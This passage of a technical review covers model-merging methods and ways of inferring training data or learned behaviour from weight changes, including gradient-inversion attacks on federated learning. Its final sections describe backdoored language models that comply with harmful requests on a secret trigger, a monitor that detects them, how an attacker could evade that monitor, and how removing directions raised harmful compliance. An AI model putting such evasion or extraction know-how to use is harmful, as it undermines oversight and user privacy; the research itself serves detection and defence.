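To measure the overlap between two tasks in a layer, Xia averages the squared cosines between their 16-dimensional subspaces:

O_ij = ‖V_iᵀV_j‖² / 16,

where the columns of V_i are task i's 16 directions. The value is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. Random subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would average 16/768, or 0.021. The ViT-B/16 experts averaged 0.179.

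Tasks with similar images overlapped most, with values of 0.338 for handwritten digits and house numbers and 0.272 for satellite and aerial images. Even the lowest value, 0.130 for digits and general scenes, was about seven times the value expected by chance. This pattern is expected if each update is a weighted sum of layer inputs, because similar images produce similar inputs. The overlap between unrelated tasks may simply reflect a large component shared by all inputs to a layer, which every task's update would tend to include.

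The cosine between whole updates was much lower, averaging 0.083. This cosine also depends on the output side, so it can be near zero when two updates act on the same inputs but change the outputs in unrelated directions. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a similar result from the work on Iso-CTS, which *No Task Left Behind* (2025) introduced. In that work, updates with a small cosine could still overlap substantially in their strongest directions, and the cosine only weakly predicted the benefit of merging.

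### Two altered versions of the projection

Xia computed the 16 strongest input directions of the summed update and removed them from every task, to test whether it matters which task's directions JNSP removes. This shared-basis version scored 86.51%, 2.94 points below JNSP but 8.94 above TIES. Most of JNSP's improvement over TIES therefore doesn't require knowing which task uses which direction.

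A sequential version removes from each update only the directions of tasks earlier in the list. With eight directions per task, it scored 69.64%, compared with 88.03% for the ordinary version. The digits task, first in the list, kept 99.59% accuracy, while the scenes task, last in the list, fell to 36.14%.

The scenes result is the most informative. Scenes was the last task, so the sequential version removed the directions of all seven other tasks from its update, just as ordinary JNSP does. The scenes update was therefore the same in both merged models, yet accuracy on scenes was 35 points lower in the sequential one. The loss must have come from the other tasks' updates, which still acted on directions that ordinary JNSP would have protected. This is good evidence that an update's strongest input directions matter to its task. Xia did not test bases chosen in other ways, such as from gradients,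 so the result doesn't show that these directions are the best ones to protect.

### The objection from essential subspaces

*Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) rejects singular values as the measure of importance. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware Model Merging in the Essential Subspace for Multi-Task Knowledge Aggregation*, develop the argument further. If one drops some terms of the decomposition, the average squared error in the layer's output is

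Σ_i σ_i² × average of (v_i · x)²,

summed over the dropped terms. Suppose an update has singular value 3 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1), and a typical input is (0.1, 2). The term with the larger singular value changes the output by only 0.3, and the other changes it by 2. Keeping the term with the larger singular value would discard most of the update's effect.

The objection does not apply if ΔWᵀΔW is proportional to the input covariance. The average of (v_i · x)² is then proportional to σ_i², so each term of the error is proportional to σ_i⁴ and ranking by singular value is correct. But in ViT-B/32, the strongest directions of the Gram matrices only partly matched those of real inputs, so ranking by singular value can differ from ranking by error.

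The alternative, essential-subspace merging (ESM), needs a few unlabelled examples, normally 32 per task. It passes them through each expert, records the inputs to every layer and computes the output changes ΔWx. It then keeps only the part of ΔW that acts along the output directions where these changes are largest. With eight tasks, each task gets an eighth of the output directions. ESM gives more weight to directions with larger output changes, orthogonalises across tasks much as TSV does, and scales the result by a factor chosen on validation data. It uses the inputs to select directions, but these directions are in the output space, unlike JNSP's.

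| Average score (Li, Qi and colleagues) | ViT-B/16, 8 tasks | ViT-B/16, 20 tasks | RoBERTa-Base, 8 tasks | Llama-3.2-3B, 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 75.4 | 65.8 | 58.5 | 42.1 |
| TSV | 89.0 | 80.6 | 67.0 | 43.8 |
| Iso-CTS | 91.1 | 82.4 | not reported | not reported |
| WUDI-Merging | not reported | not reported | 70.7 | not reported |
| ESM with singular vectors instead | 89.6 | 82.1 | 66.3 | 43.2 |
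| ESM | 91.6 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 45.4 |
| Separate experts | 94.6 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 48.5 |

The comparison between ESM and its singular-vector version is the most direct evidence on the dispute. Compared with the singular-vector version, using output changes raised accuracy by 2.0 points with eight image tasks and 3.2 with twenty, and raised the RoBERTa score by 8.0. ESM beat the singular-vector version even with one unlabelled example per task. In a much smaller test, Evans, Etheridge and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection*, merged five three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. A basis computed from the base model's output errors gave a lower error than one computed from the updates' singular vectors.

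JNSP's lead over other singular-vector methods may reflect weak implementations of those methods. Xia repeated the image experiment on the public experts that Li, Qi and colleagues used, and JNSP scored 89.2%. On those experts, Xia's implementation of Iso-CTS reached 86.6%, well below the 91.1% in the table. Task arithmetic scored almost the same in both papers (75.5% and 75.4%), so a general difference in evaluation is unlikely to explain the gap. Xia also acknowledges that the TSV implementation scores 1.8 points below TSV's published result for unknown reasons.

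### JNSP's reply and concession

Xia accepts that a direction's singular value need not reflect its importance, but replies that JNSP never reduces an update to its own strongest directions. JNSP keeps a weak direction of task i in full unless it lies among another task's top 16. The objection as stated is about compression, so it applies more to TSV than to JNSP.

Xia concedes that JNSP's deletions from task i's update can include a direction that matters to task i's outputs. This happens when the direction has a small singular value for task i and is also one of another task's strongest. Xia has not tested how often such deletions occur, or whether activations would be a better basis for choosing which directions to delete.

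The objection also applies to JNSP in another way, because its projection is meant to protect task j's inputs but protects the directions in which task j's update is strongest. If many of task j's inputs lie along a direction that its update barely changes, the other updates can still disturb them. *PACT* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which tasks rely on directions that their own main updates leave untouched. By its measure, one task's main update directions can cover up to 48% of such a subspace for another task, as the scenes task's directions do for the satellite-image task.

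The two methods also differ on low-energy directions, which ESM discards and JNSP mostly retains. When Li, Qi and colleagues added only the low-energy parts of 19 other updates to a model, its accuracy on the target task fell substantially. *AdaRank* (2025) tests more directly which directions matter by adding an update's singular components to a merged model one at a time and recording the change in loss on the target task and on all tasks together.

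### The failure on RoBERTa-Large

Xia also merged eight RoBERTa-Large experts for the GLUE language tasks. JNSP averaged 31.4, far below the 59.7 that task arithmetic averaged with the usual scaling factor of 0.2. Cheng and colleagues report that WUDI-Merging kept 88.8% of the experts' performance on the same kind of model.

Overlap does not explain the failure, since it averaged 0.142 in the language model, which is nine times chance but slightly lower than in the image model. Xia suggests that part of the gap comes from scaling, because JNSP adds its updates at full strength and the unscaled sum is far from optimal on these language tasks, "unlike in vision". But Xia's own image results contradict the claim about vision. On ViT-B/16, the unscaled sum scored only 26.5%, compared with 75.2% at a factor of 0.2. Adding updates at full strength is therefore harmful in both settings, and the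 projection corrects for it only in the image model.

The table separates the scores for QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, from those for the other seven tasks. All four methods add the updates without a scaling factor.

| RoBERTa-Large (calculated from Xia's scores) | QQP | Average of the other seven | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the updates | 80.4 | 33.9 | 39.8 |
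| JNSP | 49.3 | 28.9 | 31.4 |
| Shared-basis version | 21.7 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| JNSP with averaged common part | 31.5 | 74.9 | 69.5 |

In the plain sum, QQP does well and the other tasks do badly. Removing the sum's strongest directions reverses this. Both results could be explained by a QQP update much larger than the others, which would dominate the sum. JNSP would then fail because it removes only the part of QQP's update that lies in the other tasks' top 16 directions, leaving a large remainder that still interferes with those tasks. WUDI-Merging reduces such an imbalance by dividing each task's loss by the squared size of its update, which clearly improved its results on RoBERTa-Large. Xia does not report the sizes of the language updates, so this explanation is a conjecture. Scaling all updates to the same size before the projection would test it.

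Xia tentatively suggests that the removed directions contain structure that every language task needs. The version in the table's bottom row gives this some support. It separates the eight strongest directions of the summed update, adds back the average of the tasks' changes along them, and applies JNSP to the rest. It scored 6.2 points more than the version that deletes the common directions entirely. However, deleting them raised the average from 39.8 to 63.3, so keeping them at full strength is worse than deleting them. Xia also chose the number eight by comparing merged scores.

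Singular-vector methods can work on language models. TSV, for example, beat task arithmetic by 8.5 points on RoBERTa-Base. Results are worse when the experts don't specialise in clearly distinct tasks. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged randomly chosen fine-tuned models and found that subspace methods often did worse than task arithmetic. The paper attributes this to the models' updates, which need not form stable subspaces and may conflict.

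### Conflict or shared benefit

Overlap between input directions shows only that two updates act on similar inputs, although JNSP treats it as a sign of conflict. Whether the updates reinforce or counteract each other depends on their output changes. In the one-neuron example, reversing B's sign turned double counting into cancellation without changing the overlap. The supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* also notes that interference between overlapping vectors can be constructive or destructive.

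Xia's image results do not link overlap to damage either. The digit and house-number tasks overlapped most, yet TIES and task arithmetic had some of their highest scores on them. Across the eight tasks, the gap between TIES and JNSP correlated with overlap at only −0.27.

Wu and Pan (2026), in *GRAM*, treat overlap as an advantage. They group tasks with similar update directions and merge each group separately, which produces two models instead of one. They measure similarity on the output side and aim to fit several updates into a small shared set of directions, where similar updates lose less. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) instead interprets overlap as a risk of conflict. It found that updates from models trained on six visual domains overlapped much more than updates from models trained on eight different tasks. This overlap might also arise because models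 that learn the same task in different domains need many of the same changes.

A broader test suggests that the effect of overlap depends on the merging method. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) merged all 190 pairs of 20 image experts with five methods and tried to predict the results from 28 measures, including the overlap of input and output directions. No single measure was enough to predict the results, and some correlated with better results under one method and worse results under another. The most consistent predictors measured how similar the two models' loss gradients were. These require a few examples from each task, so they include information about the outputs that input directions lack.

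### Leaving the space of task vectors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, studied the space spanned by the experts' weight changes, which is different from a layer's input span but easy to confuse with it. They flatten each expert's entire weight change into one vector, so the weighted sums of nine experts' vectors form a space of at most nine dimensions. Tuning the coefficients of task arithmetic searches only this space.

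The researchers trained merged ViT-B/32 models further on a held-out 10% of each task's training data. They split each resulting weight change into a part inside the task-vector space and a part orthogonal to it. The full change raised accuracy by 9.1 points for a TSV merge, 17.7 for task arithmetic and 19.8 for TIES. The part inside the space changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points in every case.

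This does not show that useful updates leave the input span of a layer. Scaling expert A's change in one layer but not in another generally gives an update outside the space of whole-model task vectors, even though every row of both changes keeps its direction. That space also has only nine dimensions, while the model has tens of millions of weights, so almost any further training would leave it. More surprisingly, when Yang and colleagues added a single gradient direction to the space and sampled weights at random from the enlarged space, average accuracy for task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 rose from 65.1% to 68.8%.

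## 2024 to 2026: inferring training data and new behaviours from a weight change

Model merging needs only rough statistics of a task's inputs. Recovering the inputs themselves is harder, because different sets of inputs and coefficients can produce the same ΔW. Researchers therefore combine the weight change with other information, such as a list of candidate inputs or the weights of another layer.

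### Reconstructing images from the first layer

A network's first layer receives the training data, so its inputs stay the same throughout training. Under plain gradient descent, each row of its weight change ΔW₁ is exactly a weighted sum of training inputs. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to reconstruct a training set from a network's initial and final weights.

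Their algorithm takes the leading right singular vectors of ΔW₁ as a basis for the space that contains the data. It then searches this space for points that could account for the change in the last layer's weights. For each set of candidate points, it computes the last layer's inputs in the trained network and measures how much of that layer's weight change lies outside the span of those inputs. Gradient descent adjusts the candidates to shrink this remainder.

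In the two-input example, the first layer alone isn't enough to distinguish the training points x1 = (1, 0, 1) and x2 = (0, 1, 1) from their sum, (1, 1, 2), which lies in the same span. The nonlinear function between the layers helps separate them. A ReLU unit with weights (1, −2, 0) outputs 1 on x1 and 0 on x2, but 0 on their sum, so training on the sum would have given the last layer a different input. This part of the method relies on the fixed-input approximation, because the last layer's inputs drift during training and the algorithm uses only their final values.

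Searching a smaller space leaves fewer numbers to find. In one test with 100 artificial data points from a 30-dimensional subspace of a 60-dimensional space, searching only the subspace reduced the unknowns from 6,000 to 3,000. Reconstruction then succeeded in networks about half as wide as a full search required. The subspace estimated from ΔW₁ worked as well as the true one.

They also reconstructed sets of 10 and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 coordinates, but 100 photographs span at most 100 dimensions, so the search had 10,000 unknowns instead of 307,200. This smaller search again gave better results than a full search, and still worked reasonably well on networks with five layers.

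These conditions are favourable to the attacker, who knows the initial weights, the number of training points and the dimension of their span, although a sharp drop in the singular values can also reveal the dimension. Training used no weight decay and continued until the network fitted the data almost perfectly. More than 3,072 varied photographs would normally span the whole input space, so ΔW₁ would no longer exclude any candidates.

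The paper's recovery guarantee is also narrower than its experiments. It covers networks in which only the last layer trains, and for data in a subspace, it assumes that the attacker already knows the subspace. The guarantee does not cover estimating the subspace from ΔW₁, because ΔW₁ is zero when only the last layer trains.

### Testing tokens against a shared gradient

The search is easier for text in one respect, because every input token comes from a known vocabulary. *DAGER* (2024) used this to attack federated learning, in which several parties train a model together by sending gradients to a server while keeping their data private.

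The attack uses the weighted sum directly. In the first transformer block, each row of a query layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the token embeddings that entered the layer, so the rows lie in the span of those embeddings. If the batch contains fewer tokens than the layer has input coordinates, and the output gradients are linearly independent, the rows span the same space as the embeddings. The server can then compute the embedding of every vocabulary token at every position and keep those that lie in this space.

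If the embeddings in the batch were x1 and x2 from the example, a token with embedding (1, 1, −1) would fail the test because it is orthogonal to both. A token with embedding (1, 1, 2) would wrongly pass, but a real vocabulary is very unlikely to contain such an exact combination.

The test finds the tokens at each position but not which of them belong to the same text. For models that read left to right, *DAGER* therefore extends partial texts one token at a time, runs them through the first block and tests the results against the gradient in the second block. It recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly.

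The method would not work on most task vectors. Layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 have 4,096 input coordinates, so the inputs from roughly ten pages of varied text would span the whole input space, and every token would pass the test.

### Functional Dual Anchors

Another approach is to construct artificial inputs that would produce the same weight change, whether or not they resemble the real ones. In *Model Merging with Functional Dual Anchors*, Shi, Wen and Liu (2025) do this separately for each transformer block. They feed artificial vectors, called anchors, to the pretrained block and the expert block and measure how much the outputs differ. They then adjust the anchors until a gradient step on the pretrained weights to reduce this difference points as nearly as possible in the direction of the task vector.

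The calculation is simple for one linear layer with half the squared difference as its loss. On an anchor x, the pretrained output differs from the expert's by −ΔWx, which is therefore the output gradient. The gradient step on all the anchors is then proportional to

ΔW Σ_j x_j x_jᵀ.

(The paper's printed objective compares the task vector with the gradient itself, which points the opposite way here, so a minus sign seems to be missing.)

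This uses the weighted-sum identity in reverse. Training produced ΔW from task inputs and the gradients of the task's loss. The anchors reproduce its direction with other inputs and gradients, and many different sets of anchors can do this. If ΔW has the rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the anchors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) match it perfectly, but so do (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), regardless of the data the layer was trained on.

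Consistent with this, the anchors' strongest directions moved closer to those of real inputs as optimisation proceeded. But a two-dimensional map of the vectors gave no clear evidence that the anchors themselves moved closer to real data.

The starting values matter because optimisation barely changes an anchor along directions in which ΔW is weak. Large random components in those directions would remain and worsen the match. Shi and colleagues therefore start with small random values or with rows of the expert's weight matrices. On ViT-B/32, the merged model's accuracy was 77.4% with random values at a scale of 10, 83.0% at 0.01, and 71.2% at 0.0001, where optimisation was slow. Starting from weight rows gave 83.8%.

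The researchers merge experts by training a model to match each expert's block outputs on that expert's anchors. Training can start from the pretrained model or from a model merged by another method. The table shows average scores for anchors that started as weight rows.

| Starting model (Shi and colleagues) | ViT-B/16: before | ViT-B/16: after | RoBERTa-Large: before | RoBERTa-Large: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
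| Pretrained | 55.0 | 87.3 | 37.5 | 68.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.9 | 87.8 | 59.2 | 71.8 |
| TSV | 87.4 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| WUDI-Merging | 88.9 | 89.2 | 64.5 | 69.6 |

The anchors helped most when the starting model was poor. On ViT-L/14, they changed WUDI-Merging's accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

The linear analysis does not explain these gains. If the anchors matched every expert's update perfectly in a linear layer, and the updates had full rank, minimising the squared differences would give the average of the experts. Averaging reached only 72.2% on ViT-B/16 in Hameed and colleagues' tests. The gains must therefore come from something the analysis leaves out, such as the nonlinear parts of each block or the imperfect match between anchors and task vectors.

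### Choosing public texts that fit the update

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search public text for passages that would move the pretrained model towards the fine-tuned one. They search existing text because gradient descent can't directly adjust discrete tokens as it can an anchor's coordinates.

The SELECT method first has the fine-tuned model label each passage. It then computes the passage's gradient for the last layer, both at the pretrained weights and at several points on the line from there to the fine-tuned weights. It adds passages to the selection one at a time, choosing each so that the combined gradient step points towards the fine-tuned weights. Taking the passages with the best individual scores worked worse than choosing at random, because many of those passages were nearly the same.

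For a linear layer, the match between one input's gradient step, −gxᵀ, and the weight change is

−g · (ΔWx).

This score is high if fine-tuning moved the layer's output on x in a direction that reduces the loss on x. SELECT relies on gradients adding up to a weight change, but does not try to separate ΔW into inputs and coefficients.

A high score does not show that an input was in the training data. In the two-input example, the input (1, 0, 0) was not in training, but it would score 0.5 if its output gradient were (−2, 1). Of the two training inputs, x1 scores 0.8 and x2 scores 0, because the two contributions to neuron 1's response to x2 cancel.

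Morris and colleagues tested SELECT on GPT-2 medium classifiers, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. They selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new model on them and measured its accuracy on the original task.

| Training data (Morris and colleagues) | News topics | Encyclopedia categories | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Passages the model predicts best | 63.0% | 53.0% | 54.4% |
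| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| Real training data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model also labelled the random passages, so SELECT's advantage comes from the choice of passages. The scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best model from up to 100 passes through the data using a validation set, which someone with only the weights would not have.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on web documents and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training on random passages gave a perplexity of 3.31, SELECT gave 2.30 and the real data gave 2.01. For the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT had almost no advantage over training on the passages that the model predicted best (2.61 against 2.63).

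The selected texts were hardly more similar to the real ones than random texts were. On the larger Llama model, the measured distance between the selected and real texts fell only from 1.331 to 1.329. SELECT found useful substitutes for the training data, much as Functional Dual Anchors did, but did not recover its content.

### Estimating the mixture of training data

An easier goal is to estimate how much of the training data came from each of several known sources. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) score labelled examples from each source by how well their gradient steps align with the direction to the fine-tuned weights. They compute these scores at 15 points between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, then average them by source. A fixed formula or a small trained network converts the averages into estimated shares.

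Like SELECT, the method computes its score by comparing whole gradients with the weight change, and it does not explicitly use the weighted sum of layer inputs. Besides the weights, it needs examples from the same sources as the training data.

Huang and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2 on four text-classification datasets, using 40 mixtures of classes for each. Each class counted as a source. They compared WARP with membership inference, which uses the fall in an example's loss to guess whether the example was in the training set.

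| Average error in a class's share (Huang and colleagues) | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Membership inference | 6.3 points | 14.1 points |
| WARP, best version with a fixed formula | 8.6 points | 12.7 points |
| WARP, best version with a trained network | 4.6 points | 10.4 points |

The paper claims that the fixed formula outperforms every baseline, but on BERT the formula's error is higher than that of membership inference. The trained network has the lowest average error on both models, although membership inference is better on two of the four BERT datasets. The network has a considerable advantage because it learned from 32 other models with known mixtures.

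Using classes as sources may make the problem easier. A model trained mostly on one class can lower its loss by predicting that label more often, and the gradients would reflect this bias. Sources such as code and web pages would not necessarily produce such a simple pattern in the gradients.

### Detecting backdoors from singular vectors

An auditor may care less about a model's training data than about what the model learned to do. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for new behaviours in the singular vectors of ΔW. They mainly look for backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

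The method uses the attention output projections and the MLP down-projections, whose outputs feed into the vectors that pass between blocks. From each layer's ΔW, it takes the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values. These are output directions, unlike the right singular vectors that merging methods use as input directions. As the model processes ordinary conversations, a monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. The monitor then flags any conversation in which a similarity falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

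A counting argument gives an upper bound on the expected rate of false alarms. The newest of n ordinary conversations has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value for a direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably in part because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside the range for several directions at once.

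| Fine-tuning method (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Type of backdoor | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA | Multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two types | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Multiple triggers | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | One type | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest detection was low in that case because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and would have widened the normal ranges. To check, they trained another model with unusual triggers. The monitor then flagged 53% of prompts before the model responded, up from 27%, but the share flagged by the end of the response rose only to 70%. Common trigger words can therefore explain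 only part of the problem, although the new model's partly incoherent responses make the comparison less reliable.

On the five models trained by reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. An earlier detection method, BEAT, caught between 0.3% and 32% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

The monitor also works on some models whose developers tried to make them forget a subject. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one such model, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security in another. Removing the same directions from a safety-trained model's activations, together with a short addition to the prompt, raised its compliance with harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%.

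An attacker who knows about the monitor could reorder the model's hidden coordinates, which would make subtracting the base weights meaningless, but the reordering would be detectable from the unusually large weight difference. Without subtracting the base weights, the monitor's detection rate ranged from 7% to 100% across the reinforcement-learning models, with about 10% false alarms.

The weighted sum of inputs appears only in an appendix, as a reason to expect a rank-one update after training on a single input. The columns of ΔW explain the method better. Under plain gradient descent they are weighted sums of output gradients, so if many backdoor examples push a layer's output in the same direction, their contributions add up and can produce a left singular vector with a large singular value.

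This would also explain why the number of training examples on a subject poorly predicts the directions the subject produces. Zhong and Raghunathan had an AI model describe the directions in the open model OLMo, based on the conversations that activated them most. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the fine-tuning data they sampled but appeared in none of the descriptions, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three.

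### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also leave traces in how a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The researchers averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted these averages into lists of related tokens, and added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its writing changed.

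The study covered 33 models that the team or other researchers had trained to believe false facts, give bad advice, play a word-guessing game or prefer cats. The cat model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, yet "cat" and "kitty" were among the top tokens. Adding the difference to a model trained on false facts about baking made it answer a request for a joke with text about cakes.

To measure how informative the differences are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify. The agent with the differences received one of the top two grades in only 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

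The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting, because all the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject and a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with its value from the original model. The loss rose on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and fell on ordinary text in two of them.

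The study does not use weight changes or the weighted sum, and the researchers say the mechanism remains unclear. The weighted sum could explain it if a layer's inputs share a large common component. Suppose the training inputs are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and both have the same error signal, e = −ηg. The unrelated input (10, −1, −1) has a dot product of 99 with each of them, so its output changes by 198e, almost as much as the 201e change on the first training input. Fine-tuning on a single subject would then shift the model's activations on nearly any text.

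Mixing in unrelated data should weaken such a shift, because those examples produce error signals that oppose it. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples considerably reduced the traces. With equal amounts of both, no agent scored high enough on average to count as identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning. The mixture also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.
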